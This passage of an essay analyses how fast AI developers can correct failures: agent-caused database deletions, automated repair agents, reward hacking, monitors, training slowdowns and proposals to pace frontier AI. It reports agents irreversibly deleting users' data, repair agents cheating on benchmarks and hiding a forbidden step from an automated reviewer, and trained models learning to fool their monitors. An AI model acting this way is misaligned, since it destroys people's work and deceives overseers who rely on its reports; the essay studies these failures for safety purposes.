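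OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) makes a related argument that releasing increasingly powerful systems gradually gives people time to adapt and lets developers learn from each release. OpenAI added that it would change its plans if the dangers of release came to outweigh the benefits. Wentworth's fusion generator example is a problem for this argument too, because developers learn from a gradual release only about failures that somebody notices.

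### Whether milder failures come first

Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism depends on severe failures being preceded by milder ones of the same kind. The PocketOS deletion was preceded by one eleven days earlier, when antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, asked Railway for help after deleting the wrong volume with the same command. The post doesn't mention an AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the loss was permanent, because the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions through the company's website. Railway's staff therefore understood the fault before the PocketOS deletion, but the company extended the recovery period to the command only afterward.

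Companies can also watch for the wrong warnings. Before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, which killed 15 people, the company took a falling rate of personal injuries as a sign of safety. Ordinary injuries are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, there had already been eight serious releases of flammable material from the unit that exploded, none of which had led BP to replace the outdated equipment.

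Training can teach a model to hide its failures, as Google's run with the misapplied penalty suggests, whereas a refinery doesn't adapt to its inspectors. Developers may then lose the warnings while the cause of the failures remains. The influence-seeking systems in Christiano's story also give no warning, because they behave well until the end.

Serious deception could also be preceded by milder cases, since less capable models should be worse at deceiving and get caught. The evidence so far supports this, as developers have found many cases of models hiding what they were doing, none of them catastrophic. But these discoveries depended on people seeing the models' mistakes, often in their written reasoning, and the UK AI Security Institute finds that newer models are harder to monitor, so later failures may be less visible than early ones.

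### Whether developers can block irreversible actions in advance

If developers could list every irreversible action, they could require an agent to get permission before taking one, and learning from failure would be much safer. Software from the database company Prisma blocks an agent's most destructive commands until a person consents. The company considers this insufficient and wants to make such actions impossible to start.

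Asking for consent can fail because the person may share the agent's mistake. Grigorev saw the agent say that it would destroy some duplicate resources, thought this sounded logical and let it continue. He hadn't noticed that the agent was now working from an old file that also listed the live database. If the software had asked for his consent, he would probably have given it.

A list of forbidden commands can also easily miss some. After Railway's change, docrocket-mad asked for help with live data lost through a different command, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. Even an ordinary command can be destructive when it reaches the wrong target. The Mythic Society's agent wrote a command that seemed to apply only to cache folders, but an empty variable turned it into a command to delete everything. In the case of the 48,218 files, InternetUA's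 *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) explains that the agent was clearing out a test copy in which 614 folders were links to the real ones.

A safety filter can also prevent an agent from stopping harm. The CyberSec Guru reports that the Mythic Society's agent detected the deletion and twice tried to stop it, but that a safety classifier blocked both attempts as interference with the user's work.

Protecting the data works better than judging each command. Dropbox's version history protected the professor's notes without anyone having to predict how an agent might delete them. Railway's 48-hour recovery period would have saved PocketOS from days of disruption, since its founder noticed the loss within minutes. Grigorev now builds a new copy of his database from a backup every night and checks that it is readable. If such measures prevented nine in ten irreversible harms in the earlier example, the yearly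 risk would fall from 2% to 0.2% and the 30-year risk from 45% to 6%. Without them, the lag would have to fall from 10 days to one to reduce the risk by the same amount.

Restoring a backup can't make people forget a published secret or reverse a death. Developers can still identify many of the routes to such harm, including outgoing network traffic, payments and drug orders, and require approval there. Approval requirements work better against sudden disasters than against the gradual loss of control in Christiano's first story. Each decision in that story is small, permitted and reversible on its own, so none would trigger a request for approval. By the time people want to reverse them all, they may depend on the systems too heavily to do it.

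## Speeding up repair or slowing the optimizer

Backups and permissions limit the damage an exploit can do, but the exploit keeps spreading until a repair takes effect. During the correction lag, its odds grow by a factor of e^(ρτ), where ρ is the spread rate and τ is the lag. The factor depends only on the product of the two, so halving either one has the same effect. In the invented training run with a lag of 100 steps, this reduces the factor from 148 to about 12.

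Developers can also run fewer training steps per hour. If the hypothetical run completed one step every two hours instead of every hour, a repair that takes 100 hours would arrive after 50 steps instead of 100.

| Change to the invented run | Share of attempts when the repair takes effect | Exploited attempts by then | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2,750 | None |
| Halve the lag | 1.2% | 222 | More reviewers or better tools |
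| Run half as many steps per hour | 1.2% | 222 | The run takes twice as long |
| Halve the spread rate with smaller updates | 1.2% | 445 | The model needs about twice as many steps to learn the same amount |

Smaller updates leave more exploited attempts because the exploit takes twice as many steps to reach the same share.

Faster repair is usually more attractive because useful training continues at full speed. However, better repair tools don't help with an exploit nobody has noticed. Slowing the optimizer holds back unnoticed exploits too, but it also delays everything else the model learns.

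### Automated repair

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents retrain models to remove known faults. For each of ten faults, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and trained a small model of 2 to 7 billion parameters with it for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks and disqualified the method if the model's general abilities had clearly declined.

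The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score),

where 1 is a perfect score. A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any one benchmark fails to improve.

| Fault | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
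|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
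| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten faults, the best method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

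The agents cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, but the comparison favours the agents because the humans could not test and revise their ideas.

A weaker model can also help repair a stronger one. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap on the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

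These times cover only part of a correction lag, because the agents started with a known fault and several benchmarks that measured it. In the invented run, repair takes 16 of the 100 hours, so even an instant repair would leave a lag of 84 hours. Anthropic acknowledges that some faults are too rare or too new to have benchmarks.

The agents also repaired the models but left the rewards unchanged, so a model could learn the exploit again in a flawed environment. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Automatic repair of the environments themselves looks less promising, since most of the stricter tests that language models wrote for code training environments rejected the correct solution.

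### Repair agents with exploits of their own

A repair agent that tries to raise a benchmark score is optimizing a proxy, so it can find exploits too. Chen and colleagues had a monitor read about 1,600 of the agents' transcripts and found cheating in 2.4% of them. They excluded those transcripts. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data that imitated the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer that had to approve their code.

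Even honest agents benefit from luck when they make many attempts. If 150 methods are equally good and chance moves each score by about 3 percentage points, the best score will be about 8 points too high on average. Retesting the top-scoring method on fresh data removes this error.

The monitor and the agents both ran on Opus 4.8, so they may have shared blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

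Using a different model as the monitor may not be enough. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports an experiment in which a language model judged a 4-billion-parameter model's answers during training and penalized hacks. The trained model learned to fool the judge, for example by adding reassuring explanations after its code, and the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. Three judges from other developers, not used in the training, lost 30–34% of their accuracy on the same answers.

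The researchers also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. Those with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. Random mistakes have no pattern for the model to learn, so a check on a repair agent should above all make different mistakes from the agent and from the score the agent is trying to raise.

Running the repaired system and checking the result directly is therefore better than having a similar model evaluate the repair. The agent should also have no access to the test data, a restriction Chen and colleagues enforced through the operating system. Developers who use one test to choose between repairs need another for the final evaluation. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmark to choose which methods to test further, then evaluated those methods with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed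 to provoke bad behaviour. Using varied tests also helps, since agents that optimized a single benchmark did not find a repair that worked more generally.

### Ways to slow training

A common way to restrain an optimizer is to penalize it for moving away from the starting model. The training algorithm then maximizes

r − λD,

where r is the reward, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, and λ is the strength of the penalty. If an exploit earns 1, everything else earns 0, and training continues until reward and penalty balance, the odds of the exploit end up e^(1/λ) times as high as they started. An exploit that starts at one attempt in 1,000 settles at about 0.7% if λ is 0.5, but at 96% if λ is 0.1.

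The penalty limits rare correct methods in the same way. If a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, a λ of 0.5 also keeps that success rate below 1%. Developers therefore tend to choose weak penalties, which may not stop an exploit. The monitoring study used a weak penalty throughout, and the model still learned to hack in all ten unmonitored runs on the hardest problems.

Lowering the learning rate makes each update smaller. If this halves the speed at which the model learns both the exploit and useful skills, the model needs twice as many steps and about twice as much compute to reach the same skill. Without a repair, the exploit would be just as common by then. Slower learning reduces the harm only if people use the extra time to find exploits and repair the proxy.

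Early stopping limits the total distance that the model moves. Its cost can be estimated from the over-optimization curve that Gao and colleagues fitted. If x is the distance travelled divided by the distance at the peak, the true score as a share of its peak is

x(1 − ln x).

Stopping halfway to the peak keeps 85% of the best score, whereas going twice as far as the peak keeps 61%. So a developer who is unsure where the peak lies is better off stopping too early than too late. In the coding experiment by Beigi and colleagues, stopping at the peak would have avoided the later collapse in the true pass rate, but the developer would have needed the complete tests to know where the peak was.

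Scheduled pauses give people time to read the latest attempts without changing the learning. The computers can work on another run during the pauses. Suppose two training runs would each take a month on the same computers. If they take turns, each advances at half speed and both finish after two months. Compared with running them one after the other, this delays only the run that would have gone first, and a repair that takes 100 hours arrives after half as many steps in both.

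Slowing the exploit without slowing useful learning would be better still. In the monitoring study, easier problems delayed hacking by about 70 steps on average, and performance after training was about 4 percentage points higher even in runs that hacked. But no method in the study eliminated hacking without some loss of performance.

### Proposals to slow development

In 2026, people at the leading AI companies began to ask for a similar limit on the whole industry. Their main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then speed up the next round. In July, 1,224 employees signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (reprinted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories wanted the option to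 buy time for safety work and did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more specific proposal in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he wants companies to slow down enough to steer safely. He proposes a law that would bar developers from using a much stronger new model to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A government agency could extend this wait.

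Anthropic unilaterally adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait. The people who repair faults therefore get the new model before the people who build its successor.

The wait delays progress by less than its full length, because capability research continues with older models. If the new model would make that research s times as fast, a wait of w days costs

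w(1 − 1/s)

days of progress. With a speed-up of 20%, 14 days cost about 2 days and 90 days cost 15. If the new model doubles the speed, the costs rise to 7 and 45 days. The rule therefore slows development most when self-improvement is strongest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofit METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. That figure measures the effect of all AI help, so the gain from one new model is probably smaller.

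Whether such a wait is long enough depends on the correction lag. OpenAI took five days to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o and about four months to retire the personality behind ChatGPT's goblins. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its earliest test incident. Even a 90-day wait would have covered only the first of these. Another of Amodei's proposals suits correction better because it would block the training or release of models whose safety had not kept pace with their abilities. A developer would have to wait until the safety work was done, however long it took.

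The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the plan far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calculates that if six more generations of models lead to a loss of control, six 14-day waits would postpone it by 84 days. This generously assumes that all progress stops during each wait. If research with older models continued at half speed, the delay would be 42 days. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop even if its competitors don't.

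David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects that the plan goes too far. He called it "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Large laboratories can spread the fixed costs of audits and assessments over one family of models, but firms that make many small custom models can't.

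Amodei's framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which answers much of this objection. But it leaves out small models that people can download and modify, which safety advocates also consider dangerous. Extending the rules to those models would bring back the cost problem. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts the need for regulation but objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow.

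A company that waits alone may also lose its lead to one that doesn't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the laboratories to players who would all benefit from slowing down together but each have a reason to keep going whatever the others do. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A 90-day wait that sets a company back 45 days could use up half of a three-month lead.

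Saunders (2026) reports in *AIPolitics 29* that Sacks told Amodei in September to slow down without waiting for anyone's permission. Acting alone, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, moved staff to safety and security, and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Yet its 14-day wait is much shorter than the one it wants the law to impose on everyone, which suggests that competition limits how far one company will go. By early December, Congress had passed no new law in response to Amodei's proposals.

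### Whether AI speeds up finding or fixing more

More capable AI could shorten the correction lag, but it could also find exploits faster. Optimists think AI can take over most of the repair work. *Alignment is not solved* argues that a human-level automated alignment researcher is in sight. It reports that during 2025 Claude came to write almost all of the code for alignment research and do most of the transcript reading. Chen and colleagues' results support the optimistic view for faults that a benchmark can measure, and the large number of security repairs at Anthropic suggests that AI also helps when a company owns the code it has to fix.

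Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). AI also increases the amount of work to check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Volunteer software maintainers and Anthropic's reviewers of training environments have already fallen behind as their workloads grew.

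Any stage of repair that still needs a person limits the gain from automation. Suppose AI makes detection, repair and rollout in the invented run ten times as fast, but people still need 10 hours to confirm each exploit. The lag falls from 100 hours to 19, and speeding up the automated stages further can't bring it below 10. If AI also lets training run five times as many steps per hour, the optimizer takes 95 steps during the lag, almost as many as the original 100. Automating the human check would remove the bottleneck, but a mistaken automated check could let the exploit continue indefinitely.

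To settle the question, developers would have to measure both speeds over several generations of models. They could record how fast each exploit spreads and how many training steps pass between its first use and its repair, then check whether the product of the two is rising or falling. They would also need to count how many exploits appear and how many repairs last, because the backlog can keep growing even if the lag for each exploit is short.

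Such records omit exploits that nobody finds. Developers could estimate how many they miss by secretly planting known loopholes in some environments and counting how many reviewers catch, although real exploits may be harder to recognize than planted ones. They could also give the same model equal amounts of compute to search for exploits and to repair them, and repeat the test with each new generation of models. If lasting repairs increased faster than new exploits, that would be good evidence for the optimistic view.
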